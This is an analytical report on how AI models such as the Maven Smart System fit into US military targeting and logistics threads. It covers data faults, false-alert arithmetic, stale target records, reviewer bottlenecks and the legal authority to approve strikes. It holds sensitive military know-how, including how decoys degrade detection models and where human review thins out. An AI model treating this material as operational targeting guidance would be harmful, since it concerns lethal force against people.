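# Integrating AI models into military mission threads: data, authority, verification and evidence

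## What a mission thread is and where an AI model sits in it

Armed forces use machine-learning models to pick out vehicles in drone video, summarise intelligence reports, steer unmanned vehicles and predict which parts will fail. In each job, the model takes in data that other people and machines collected, and someone later has to act on the result. Engineers at the US Department of Defense (which the present administration calls the Department of War) call the whole sequence a mission thread. The department's *Mission Engineering Guide* (2023) defines the term as the end-to-end series of tasks, activities and events by which a force achieves a mission. Strictly, a mission thread lists what has to happen and in what order, but not who does it. A mission engineering thread also assigns the tasks to people, organisations and systems. Since a model is one of those actors, it is more useful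 here to use "mission thread" in the wider sense, which includes the people, the systems and the data they exchange.

A mission thread that ends in physical force is a kill chain. Most of the public argument about military AI concerns the model inside the kill chain, such as how often it mistakes a bus for a tank. But a correct detection can still lead to a bad strike if the map is old or the wrong person approves it, and a mediocre model may do little harm if someone downstream catches its mistakes. Whether anyone can trust the output may depend more on how the model connects to the data and people around it than on the model itself.

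### One attack, step by step

The usual sequence for a long-range attack is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, supplied the first verbs in a 1996 speech about what sensors would soon make possible, and "engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

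The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes deliberate targeting, in which planners schedule attacks on known targets 72 to 96 hours ahead, from dynamic targeting, which covers targets such as a truck-mounted missile launcher first detected that day. The steps are the same in substance, but in dynamic targeting the staff may have only minutes to complete them. The services restrict distribution of their detailed manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), so public information about who does what comes from broader doctrine. The division of work surely varies between commands.

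To find the launcher, a drone or satellite has to pass over it and someone has to notice it. The data are images, radar returns and reports, and the system that handles them may be the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that US commands use to combine data, select targets and follow operations. Its feeds include object detection from drone video (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). An intelligence analyst decides whether a detected object deserves a second look.

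Fixing means establishing what the object is and exactly where it is. The analyst compares the image with maps, earlier pictures, other intelligence and the no-strike list, a database of places and things that the force has put under protection. In a reservation to the alliance's targeting doctrine, printed in NATO (2016), Italy places positive identification in this step only for dynamic targets. On that reading, someone identifies a planned target earlier, perhaps days earlier, and the identification can be out of date before the aircraft takes off.

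Then the launcher drives away. Tracking it takes a steady supply of time-stamped positions, a sensor that stays on it and a shared map that shows everyone involved its latest position. In an air operations centre, the combat operations division runs the day's dynamic targeting, so its staff and the people who control the sensors are responsible for maintaining the track.

At the target step, the staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to people nearby and check the rules of engagement. They need to know which aircraft and munitions are available and where friendly troops are. Manson (2026) reports in *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven* that Maven pairs targets with weapons. This step also includes target validation, the check that the proposed target is what it is said to be and that the force may lawfully attack it. The joint force commander and the air component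 commander make the decision, or the joint force commander assigns it to others.

Engaging turns the approval into an order. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that for Army artillery, Maven can send the target and the fire order directly to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System once a human has approved. That system controls Army and Marine guns. In the air, the weapon's operator has the authority to engage on planned missions, within the rules of engagement and the day's special instructions. A crew diverted to the launcher first needs approval for the new mission.

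The last step is to find out what the weapon hit. This work uses fresh imagery and the crew's mission report, and Maven is among the tools that support it. U.S. Air Force doctrine makes the intelligence division and an assessment team in the strategy division responsible. Their assessment may come long after the attack. It is also used to draw up the next list of targets, so an error in it feeds into that list.

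According to the same doctrine, the air component commander should consider having staff do these steps simultaneously when time is short. This saves minutes, but an officer could then be choosing a weapon while an analyst is still working out what the object is.

### Four places for a model

Target detection and nomination happen in the find and fix steps. The model outputs a candidate: an object with a label and a position. A person then nominates it for the list of targets that the commander will approve. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that staffs have recently done most of the coordination behind the list for air attacks in Excel and PowerPoint, and have found it very hard to keep the versions at different commands in sync. Even if the model identifies a target correctly, the list may be wrong by the time anyone reads it.

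Intelligence summaries enter the mission thread earlier and affect more of it. A language model reads reports and returns a paragraph, which influences where the commander points the sensors and which threats the staff take seriously. The age and reliability of the original report can be lost in the summary, and this risk is easy to overlook because the summary doesn't lead directly to the use of a weapon. Defense officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). That figure covers all kinds of processing, of which summaries are only a part. Reading that much would take about 10,000 people, each reading a page a minute for ten hours, so few of those pages can have a human reader.

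In an unmanned vehicle, the model's output is movement. The thread can run from find to engage inside one machine, in which case the people who set its route, area and permitted targets have made much of the decision beforehand. Forces have used versions of this for decades. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems of the 1980s could fire on incoming missiles automatically once operators switched that mode on, and that early Tomahawk cruise missiles steered by matching the ground below to stored maps. Unlike the other uses, this one depends on a radio link. When the link drops, the vehicle has only the data and permissions it already holds.

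Failure prediction belongs to a logistics thread, which need not follow the attack sequence. A model uses sensor readings and repair records to forecast that a part will fail, and a maintenance officer decides whether to ground the aircraft or order the part. The inputs are often poor. Army units' logistics reports on fuel, ammunition and maintenance have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note. Even a correct forecast achieves little if the depot has no spare. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in September 2026 that the department was "really good" at tactical uses and "not good" at connecting its supply data.

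### What each connection needs

All of these uses need current data in a usable form. The Department of Defense gives its mission engineers a list of questions to ask about a dataset: when it was last updated, what its source is and whether that source is authoritative, how much confidence it deserves, and whether it is complete. The list was written for simulation studies, but an officer about to act on a model's output could ask the same questions. Getting data in a usable form is harder than keeping it current. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worked through two possible applications, ammunition resupply and the planning of daily air missions, and concluded that the main obstacle in both was access to data, ahead of writing the software. Individual units keep much of that data in slides and home-made spreadsheets. Neither tool exists yet, so this conclusion is an informed but untested forecast.

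The connection also needs a person with decision authority, meaning someone whose post entitles them to approve a given action within stated limits. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). That may well be true, but it leaves open how much time and information those humans have. An approver with thirty seconds and no view of the source image has the same formal authority as one with an hour and the whole file.

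Test results have to hold for the system that the force fields. The Department of Defense separates measures of performance, effectiveness and success. For the launcher, these might be the share of launchers that the model detects in test images, the number of launchers that the force tracks and destroys, and whether the missile fire stops. A laboratory score is evidence of performance, but it is little evidence of effectiveness or success until someone runs the test with the real sensors, software version and crew. Maven uses Anthropic's model Claude, and Newsmax reports that the Pentagon has declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. If the department replaces the model, earlier tests will describe a system that no longer exists. The problem gets worse with agentic systems, in which a model pursues a goal over many steps with tools and memory.

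Finally, someone must be able to reconstruct the decision afterwards from a decision record, which logs the data, model output, warnings, people and actions behind it. After a strike on the wrong target, such as the one at Minab in Iran, investigators need this record to tell whether the cause was a model's error, an old database entry or a warning that somebody overrode.

### The binding constraint

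Any of these needs can fail separately, and usually one failure matters more than the rest. The binding constraint is the part of a thread that limits the outcome. Improving other parts changes little until that part improves.

In the simplest case, a model nominates 100 targets a day, the staff can validate 40 and the commander has time to approve 60. The thread delivers 40, the smallest of the three numbers. With a better model that nominates 200, it still delivers 40. The staff could validate 80 by spending half as long on each target. The higher count would look like progress, but it would not show that the checks had become worse.

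Real threads offer plainer examples. Maven sped up the Army's artillery targeting, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that gun units will now run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply speeds up too. Planned air attack runs on a 72-hour cycle, so three or four days pass between a commander's guidance and the strike even when everything works, and detecting targets an hour sooner would hardly help. One of the two was present when this delay repeatedly exasperated General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

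In every test, trial, audit and investigation of military AI, it is worth asking whether a better model alone would have changed the result. Answering this means replacing the model with one that makes fewer errors on the same inputs, keeping the thread's people, rules and time the same, and following the consequences to the end. Mission engineers already do roughly this when they compare a baseline thread with an alternative that differs in one element. Even a perfect detector would have changed nothing if the launcher had left three hours before the strike and nobody had updated its position. But if the model mistook a bus for a launcher and everyone relied on that identification, a better model would have prevented the strike.

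A "yes" doesn't settle everything, because a competent check downstream might also have prevented the strike. A "no" isn't always final either, because a model could learn to flag stale inputs. But it could do this only if it receives the date of the input, which again depends on the connection.

### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven is the best public example of a larger system being built around an AI model. It began in 2017 as an effort to label drone imagery, and Palantir developed software for it. The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters, first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the system was central to how the corps chose targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people there did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003.

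That ratio is now the standard figure used to promote the system, but it compares headcounts from different operations nineteen years apart. It doesn't measure how many of the targets were correct or how much of the gain came from the model. The two researchers credit a combination of a large shared store of data, AI tools suited to the work and a flexible way of showing people what they need. They also recommend that other units copy the corps's practice of having operators and software engineers develop the system together. If they are right, the corps's gain came largely from connecting the data, tools and people, though nobody has measured how much each part contributed.

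Today's system is government-owned and contractor-operated, and the department owns the data in it. It draws on satellites, drones, radars, intelligence reports, troop records and supply status. It shows users the battlefield on a digital map, helps them select targets, pairs those targets with weapons and, after approval, sends orders on. Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). It now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026).

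The number of Maven users has grown very fast. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then oversaw Maven, counted 20,000 active users in 2025. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told Harper's conference audience that there were about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. The war against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, took place between those dates. Mazol did not define a user, so his figures may count accounts rather than active use. Terrill reports that about 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before an August summit on it.

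Stanley told the same conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 340 a day, or about one every four minutes. That rate shows how much work now falls on the steps after detection, though it can't be used to work out how long each review took, because many people work in parallel and staffs may have prepared some of the targets long before the war.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, which gives it formal standing and stable funding. The memo moved oversight to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (called the Super Intelligence Office since November, according to Newsroom America). It also gave the Army the contracts, whose ceiling the department had raised to about $1.3 billion the year before. According to Manson, the memo promised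 that the new status would enable rigorous standards for testing and evaluation and create clear lines of accountability for performance. She does not report what the standards are, and accountability for a product's performance is different from responsibility for an attack that someone approved with its help.

Feinberg set the deadline for 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes that timeline as "aggressive". It is unclear whether the department met it. An earlier designation makes the record harder to interpret. In a 2024 press release quoted by DefenseScoop (2026), Palantir stated that Project Maven had become a program of record at the geospatial agency in 2023, but Feinberg's memo concerns the Smart System. Vincent and Terrill, each writing about three weeks after the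 deadline, report that the whole Marine Corps gained access on 1 October, but neither reports that the transition is complete or that the promised testing standards are in force.

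## Engineering analysis of how data faults pass along a thread

Suppose a drone photographs a missile launcher. Before an officer sees the launcher as a symbol on a map, people and software have to give the sighting a time and a position, convert it to the next system's format, mark its classification, move it to another network, match it to an existing record and display it. Any of these steps can introduce a fault. If the wrong value is plausible, a model further along, however good, can detect the fault only if it also receives something that contradicts that value, such as a second sensor's reading.

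### From the sensor to the screen

A tiny error in time data can be enough to cause a failure. In February 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, traced the failure to how the battery's computer calculated time. The computer counted tenths of a second as a whole number and then converted the count to a decimal. Its registers held only 24 bits, so the conversion lost a little precision, and the loss grew with the count. After 8 hours the calculated time was wrong by 0.0275 seconds, and after 100 hours by 0.3433 seconds.

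The Patriot used that time to predict where the Scud would appear next, and processed radar data only from a window around the prediction, called the range gate. A Scud covers more than 1.6 kilometres in a second, so an error of a third of a second moved the window by 687 metres. Israeli data from two weeks earlier had shown a 20% shift after 8 hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50% after about 20 hours, and the Patriot would lose the Scud. Army officials did not calculate this at the time. They warned users against "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

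No model could have found the Scud in the range gate's output, because the system had already discarded the relevant data. A second clock or a limit on running time would have exposed the fault. Rebooting took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

A position can be accurate but refer to the wrong object. On 5 December 2001, a 2,000-pound bomb killed three US Special Forces soldiers north of Kandahar. According to Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire*, the controller on the ground had changed the battery in his GPS unit during the bombing run. When the unit restarted, it sent the B-52 his own position as the aim point. The coordinates were valid, but software that knew where friendly troops were could have rejected them with a simple distance check and no machine learning. Without the troops' positions, even a very good model would have had nothing to compare the coordinates with.

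StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002), a weaker source, adds that the controller had first calculated the target's position in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy F-18s, then recalculated it in decimal degrees. Such a conversion can itself introduce an error. In an invented example, a target lies at 31.50 degrees north, which is 31 degrees 30 minutes. If a clerk copies this as 31 degrees 50 minutes, the recorded position is wrong by about 37 kilometres. Software would reject 31.75 copied as 31 degrees 75 minutes, because a degree has only 60 minutes. But 59 of the hundred possible two-digit decimals, copied this way, give a valid but wrong position. A model with map data might flag a launcher recorded in the middle of a lake, but probably not one recorded in the next town.

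There are many opportunities for this kind of slip. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025), an article for the US Army War College, describes planners who reconcile and reformat numerous spreadsheets by hand, which adds errors and delay.

The classification marking specifies who may receive the sighting. If the marking is too low, it exposes the source. If it is too high or missing, the sighting may stay on its original network. A model on the other network then receives the same input as it would if there were no launcher, so it can't detect the omission. A notice that a restricted record exists would help, though the notice may itself have to be secret. MeriTalk's *DOD’s AI Push Faces Data, Technology, and Policy Barriers* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that the department needed clear,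 high-quality data tags so that it could consider classification requirements in advance.

Even correctly marked data can fail to transfer because there is no link. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst's remark on the school at Minab was in a tool unconnected to the official targeting database. A slow link causes a different fault. If the 09:14 sighting arrives at 11:40 and the receiving system records only the arrival time, the sighting looks new when it is already two hours and 26 minutes old. A system that keeps both times can calculate the delay, but no model can recover the sighting time if only the arrival time was kept.

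Next, someone has to match the sighting to a known object. Ships broadcast their identity by radio, but such a signal "represents a radio, not necessarily a vessel", as Winkler (2012) warns in *AIS Data Quality and the Authoritative Vessel Identification Service (AVIS)*, a presentation on the US Coast Guard's systems. He proposes checking the signal against outside records such as radio licences and ship registers.

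The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made a much worse matching error on 3 July 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history office, describes two mismatches. An operator first attributed a military identification signal, probably from an F-14 on the ground, to the airliner, which had just taken off. Then the captain asked about the contact by its original track number, 4474. By then, the ship's computer had filed the airliner under 4131, the number another US ship had given it, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. The crew answered that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet, but the airliner was climbing.

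Another study, *The Vicennes incident*, treats the mix-up of track numbers as one possible explanation of the crew's confusion, so Cox's version may be too definite. If Cox is right, software could have caught the fault. The cruiser's own radar showed the aircraft on track 4131 climbing and sending only the civilian signal. A program that kept the recent positions of both aircraft could have flagged that track number 4474 had moved from one to the other. Matching faults often leave contradictory evidence in the system, so a model is better suited to catching them than to dealing with missing data.

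The last step is the display. If the map uses the same symbol for a live video detection and for the 09:14 sighting, the officer can't tell from the map how old the sighting is, even though the database still holds that information. The software can show a warning, but someone has to act on it. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's targeting platform had alerts for records that needed re-verification and that commanders set the alerts aside.

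Provenance, the recorded origin, age and handling of a piece of data, would expose several of these faults. Every step has to pass it on with the data, because a later step can't reconstruct what an earlier one dropped.

### Few real targets, many false alerts

A model can also produce mostly false alerts when all its data are sound, because real targets are rare. In an invented example, a force searches 10,000 sites, of which 200 are real targets. The model's sensitivity is 90%, so it detects 180 of the 200 targets. Its specificity is 95%, so it correctly passes over 95% of the other 9,800 sites and raises false alerts at the remaining 490. Of the 670 alerts, 180 are correct, so the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 27%.

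In general, if *p* is the share of sites that are real targets:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

When *p* is small, the second term in the brackets dominates, and specificity matters far more than sensitivity.

| Invented case, 10,000 sites | Real targets | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
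|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 200 | 90% | 95% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Model misses no targets | 200 | 100% | 95% | 200 | 490 | 29% |
| Model raises fewer false alerts | 200 | 90% | 99% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| Half of all sites are targets | 5,000 | 90% | 95% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

The last row resembles a laboratory test in which half the images contain a launcher, and it uses the same model as the first row. A developer could truthfully report from such a test that 95% of the model's alerts were correct, but a staff that used the model to search a whole province would find that about three in four alerts were wrong.

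Better data can raise positive predictive value as much as a better model can. If other intelligence first narrows the search to 1,000 sites that include 190 of the 200 real targets, the original model finds 171 targets and raises about 41 false alerts. Its positive predictive value rises from 27% to 81%. The narrowing also excludes 10 real targets, so the model never processes images of them. The gain also depends on the other intelligence being current.

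### What old records do

A model that nominates a site often takes the site's description from a database. If 1,000 records are each ten years old and describe sites that change use at 2% a year (both figures are again invented), the chance that a given record is still right is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 0.817. About 183 records would therefore be wrong. If the records were five years old, about 96 would be wrong, and at twenty years about 332.

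This calculation doesn't use the model's accuracy. A model that reads only the record will repeat all 183 errors. One that compares the record with a recent image might find many of them, but someone has to supply the image and let the result override the record. The 2% rate is the weak point in the calculation, because a compound in a growing town surely changes use faster than an airfield, and the true rates are not public. Not all 183 errors would lead to an unlawful attack, since some of the sites will have become empty lots or different military buildings.

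Target records can be ten years old or older. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that US target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Aydogan, again citing CNN, reports that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets in Iran was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated intelligence on mobile and higher-threat sites first and left intelligence on fixed sites largely unverified.

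That order of priority is easy to defend because a launcher that drives off at 40 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres from its 09:14 position by 09:29. A building stays in place, but its use can change, and even a small yearly risk of that adds up if nobody checks for a decade.

An authoritative database, the record that an organisation treats as correct when sources disagree, can limit the spread of data faults or worsen it, depending on how well it is maintained. For US target intelligence, that database is the Modernized Integrated Database, run by the Defense Intelligence Agency. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) found that it relied heavily on manual updates and lacked the capacity for all the information that forces needed. It also fed hundreds of other intelligence, planning and operations tools, so an error in one neglected record could spread to many of them.

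In 2018, the agency began work on a replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, which is supposed to take in data automatically and track forces as they move. Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024) reported that the system was still awaiting approval to run on SIPRNet, the Pentagon's classified network. Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* later gave a target of early 2026. It is unclear whether the agency met that date. The Decoder, writing after the Minab strike, describes the transition as years behind schedule.

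### Two reviewers, one source

The usual remedy for errors is a second reviewer, which works very well if the two reviewers are independent. If each misses 5% of the errors, both will miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 error in 400. On average, fewer than one of the 183 wrong records would get through.

If both reviewers read the same stale record, all 183 get through. Each reviewer correctly confirms that the target matches the database, but their agreement is no evidence about the building itself. A model that drew on the same record would also agree, and an officer would then see three confirmations that all came from one source.

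In practice, reviewers are usually only partly independent. Suppose two reviewers have separate sources for nine sites in ten and both rely on the old record for the tenth. About 18 errors pass because of the shared record, and on average less than half an error passes because both reviewers overlooked it. A third reviewer with the same sources would remove almost none of the 18, but one new photograph of each site with a shared record would probably remove most of them. According to the Los Angeles Times, staff reviewed the Minab building several more times after the analyst's remark and never updated the targeting database. This would be unsurprising if the reviews shared a source, but the newspaper does not say what the reviewers looked at.

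Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that the department's War Data Platform would be the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence. With a single source, a correction reaches everybody, but so does an error, and there is no longer a conflicting copy in an older system that might have alerted someone. A platform could preserve these warnings by storing where each claim came from and showing conflicts instead of resolving them silently.

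### The queue moves to the reviewers

If an independent check takes 20 minutes per target, again an invented figure, 1,000 targets need about 333 person-hours of review. Finishing within a day would take 14 people working 24 hours without a break, or 42 people each working an eight-hour shift. Adding a second independent reviewer for each target would double the hours and the number of people.

The number of targets is realistic. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and that officials said the pace reduced the time for checks. The time reviewers spent on each target isn't public.

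If analysis takes 60 minutes and review takes 20, each target takes 80 minutes. A faster model that cuts analysis to one second makes that step 3,600 times faster but the whole process only about four times faster, because review still takes 20 minutes. Review then accounts for nearly all of the total time, up from a quarter.

The number of targets a model nominates matters more than how quickly it processes each one, because data ages while targets wait for review. Ten reviewers who each take 20 minutes per target can handle 30 targets an hour, so they keep up with a model that nominates 30 an hour. If a new version nominates 60, the queue grows by 30 every hour. After eight hours, 240 targets are waiting, and a target that joins the queue then will wait another eight hours, by which time a mobile launcher may have moved.

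The staff can add reviewers, drop low-priority targets or spend less time on each. Ten-minute reviews would stop the queue from growing but would not clear the 240 targets already waiting. If the shorter review raises each reviewer's miss rate from 5% to 10%, two independent reviewers will let through four times as many errors.

Stanley's statement to Congress shows how easily claims about speed can leave out time spent in the queue. He said that the department's systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time to synchronise targeting across Central Command's area had fallen from weeks to hours. The figures may describe different steps, but he doesn't define the steps. If a person spends even five minutes on target validation, the whole thread can't take only seconds.

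A model with higher specificity does reduce the review workload. In the starting case above, reviewing 670 alerts takes 223 hours, of which 163 are spent on false alerts. Raising the specificity to 99% cuts the total to 93 hours. A new model that only produces more output would instead add to the reviewers' workload.

### What officials say about data access

American officials have consistently blamed data and workflow more than models. Stanley told the subcommittee that the world's best computer-vision models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow", which he described as PowerPoint slides, fragmented systems and analysts turning between eight disconnected screens. In September, according to MeriTalk, he said that much of the department's data sat in ageing systems that other programs could not query through an interface. Matei and Reed had already written in December 2025 that disparate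 Army systems delay the sharing of information.

Separate networks are a particular difficulty. *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*, from GovCIO Media & Research, covers a 2026 panel at which Robert Shaffer, deputy director of intelligence at US Space Command, said the "toughest challenge for us is adoption". He meant using AI in the right enclave, a separately secured part of a network, and giving it access to the material it needs there. Jananne Swoopes, the Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence, wanted the operations, logistics, planning and communications staffs to share data very rapidly, both across the chain of command and up and down it.

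These officials have reasons to blame poor data. Stanley's office gains authority and money if data are the problem. None of the officials offers a measurement comparing the harm from poor data with the harm from poor models. Still, they work on connecting the systems, and they are unlikely to have all misjudged what is delaying them.

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has tried to solve the problem by ordering its components to share data. Its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 gave them 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data, system interfaces and means of access at all classification levels (Department of War, 2026). The strategy also authorised Stanley's office to order the release of any of the department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. A component that refuses a request has seven days to justify the refusal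 to an under secretary. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

An order alone will probably not make the data accessible to software. According to the strategy, a May 2021 memorandum had already required the catalogues, and Stanley dates the department's work on data standards to 2018. Eight months after the new order, he was still describing data that software could not reach.

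The order also concerns access far more than quality. It requires components to reveal what data they hold and how to get them, but not how old each record is or when somebody last checked it. Giving more users access to a database can therefore spread outdated records. Some of the separation exists for good reasons, since an intruder could use a model connected to every network to reach all of them. Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz, the chief information officer of US Strategic Command, told the same panel that her command was working on a registry of AI models and of who has access to them.

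### When the model is the limit

The model's sensitivity still matters, most clearly for the targets it misses. A false alert goes to a reviewer, who may reject it, but a missed launcher produces no alert and no review. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's estimate that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because of camouflage. At a sensitivity of 45%, the model in the starting case would find 90 of the 200 real targets and miss 110. More reviewers and faster networks would recover none of the 110 unless another source reported them. Livingstone also gives an undated figure of roughly 60% for Maven, which may describe an old version.

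Deception can also add false alerts. Suppose the enemy sets out 200 decoys that the model cannot distinguish from launchers, and the model reports 90% of them. The positive predictive value falls from 27% to 21% in the starting case, and from 65% to 39% with the model that has 99% specificity. The more specific model loses more because its higher specificity comes from rejecting ordinary sites, and the enemy has designed the decoys not to look like them.

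Unfamiliar objects and conditions cause similar trouble. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Officials Highlight ‘Problem-First’ Approach to AI Development*, Major Christopher Clark, an AI lead in the Marine Corps, said that developers train prototypes on clean, well-organised synthetic data, and that the systems often work poorly on messy, changing real data. He recommends building with the data that the system will actually meet, which he admits is difficult. This is partly a data fault, because the model's weakness comes from its training data, but an operator in the field can't fix it by connecting another database. Fixing it requires training a different model.

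Failures involving poor sensor data are harder to attribute to either the data or the model. In *War Machine Learning*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Turku, Vasankari (2026) argues that the supply, quality and infrastructure of data are the primary constraint on military AI. As evidence, he includes one of his six underlying studies, which found that models for sonar images failed because the sensor data were poor. The model would be at fault only if a better one could have extracted more from the same images, which is impossible if the images never contained the information. The dissertation draws together his own publications, so it is a reasoned position more than an independent survey of the field.

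Which side is right probably depends on the type of target. Detecting a building that has been in the database for ten years is trivial, so the age of the record matters most. A camouflaged launcher that arrived last night has no old record to mislead anyone, and the outcome depends first on whether the sensor and the model can detect it.

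## Written rules on who may act on a model's output

An officer who approves an attack on a missile launcher uses authority delegated by superiors. In US forces, the president and the defense secretary give a regional commander a mission, and that commander lets subordinates approve some kinds of attack. The rules of engagement limit when, where and against whom the force may use violence. A subordinate commander may tighten them but generally needs permission from above to loosen them.

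### From a label to an order

Nobody may fire at an object just because Maven has labeled it a launcher in a drone image. The staff must first nominate and validate the target. A military lawyer then advises on whether the law of war and the rules of engagement allow the attack, but the commander decides whether to approve it, after judging whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

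A model's output is legally only advice. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas (2026) reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions and their consequences but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain a force may use AI.

A commander who accepts a model's wrong label is responsible for the attack, just like one who accepts an analyst's mistake. Whether the commander is guilty depends on what they knew or could reasonably have found out. If the screen showed "launcher, 94%" but not that the image was three days old, the commander may have acted reasonably, and it is much harder to say who was at fault. The analyst who nominated the target, the office that set up the display and the company that built it all contributed, but the rules on attack cover their conduct in far less detail.

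Expected civilian harm also determines how senior the approver must be. In a hypothetical scheme, a duty officer may approve attacks with no expected civilian deaths, the air component commander may approve attacks with up to five, and anything above that goes to the joint force commander. Real thresholds vary by operation and are usually secret.

Suppose the launcher is parked beside an apartment building that the database lists as a disused warehouse. A correct estimate would be eight deaths, but the staff calculate zero, so the duty officer can approve the attack. The joint force commander, who might have asked for another photograph, never hears of it. The database error has changed who decides, as well as what that person knows. A better detection model would not have helped, because the existing one identified the launcher correctly. A low estimate also does not make an attack lawful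 by itself, because even two expected deaths could be excessive if the target is an empty truck.

Outsiders can't check the current US targeting procedure in detail. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and the public can read only an outdated 2018 version. According to the report, the new text says that humans currently initiate actions, and a chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

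That chapter is a forecast and doesn't authorise anyone to work this way today. At present, no attack happens unless an officer acts, so a minute's distraction may let the launcher escape. If the officer were only monitoring, the same distraction could let the attack go ahead.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed vehicles with a crew or a remote operator.

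US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may first find, track and rank possible targets. Designers must build both kinds so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The people who authorise or operate them must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

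The directive sets a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, though people often assume it bans them. Senior Pentagon officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised defences against sudden or massed attack, such as a ship's automatic guns. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. A provision catalogued in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the defense secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration.

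Whether the directive covers software that only recommends targets depends on what counts as the weapon system. Four hypothetical arrangements show where this is hard to decide.

| Arrangement | Who or what selects the target | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Software lists candidates, an officer picks one and a gun crew fires | The officer | Software probably outside the directive |
| A drone highlights vehicles and flies into the one its operator picks | The operator | Semi-autonomous weapon |
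| A drone searches an approved area and hits a vehicle that fits its settings | The drone's software | Autonomous weapon, with senior review |
| Software sends a fire order to a gun unless an officer objects within 60 seconds | The software | Autonomous weapon if software and gun count as one system |

Maven, as officials describe it, belongs in the first row. It would stay there even if the software presented 300 targets a day and the officer approved each in five seconds. The definition depends on whether a person selects the target, and it sets no minimum time or information for that decision.

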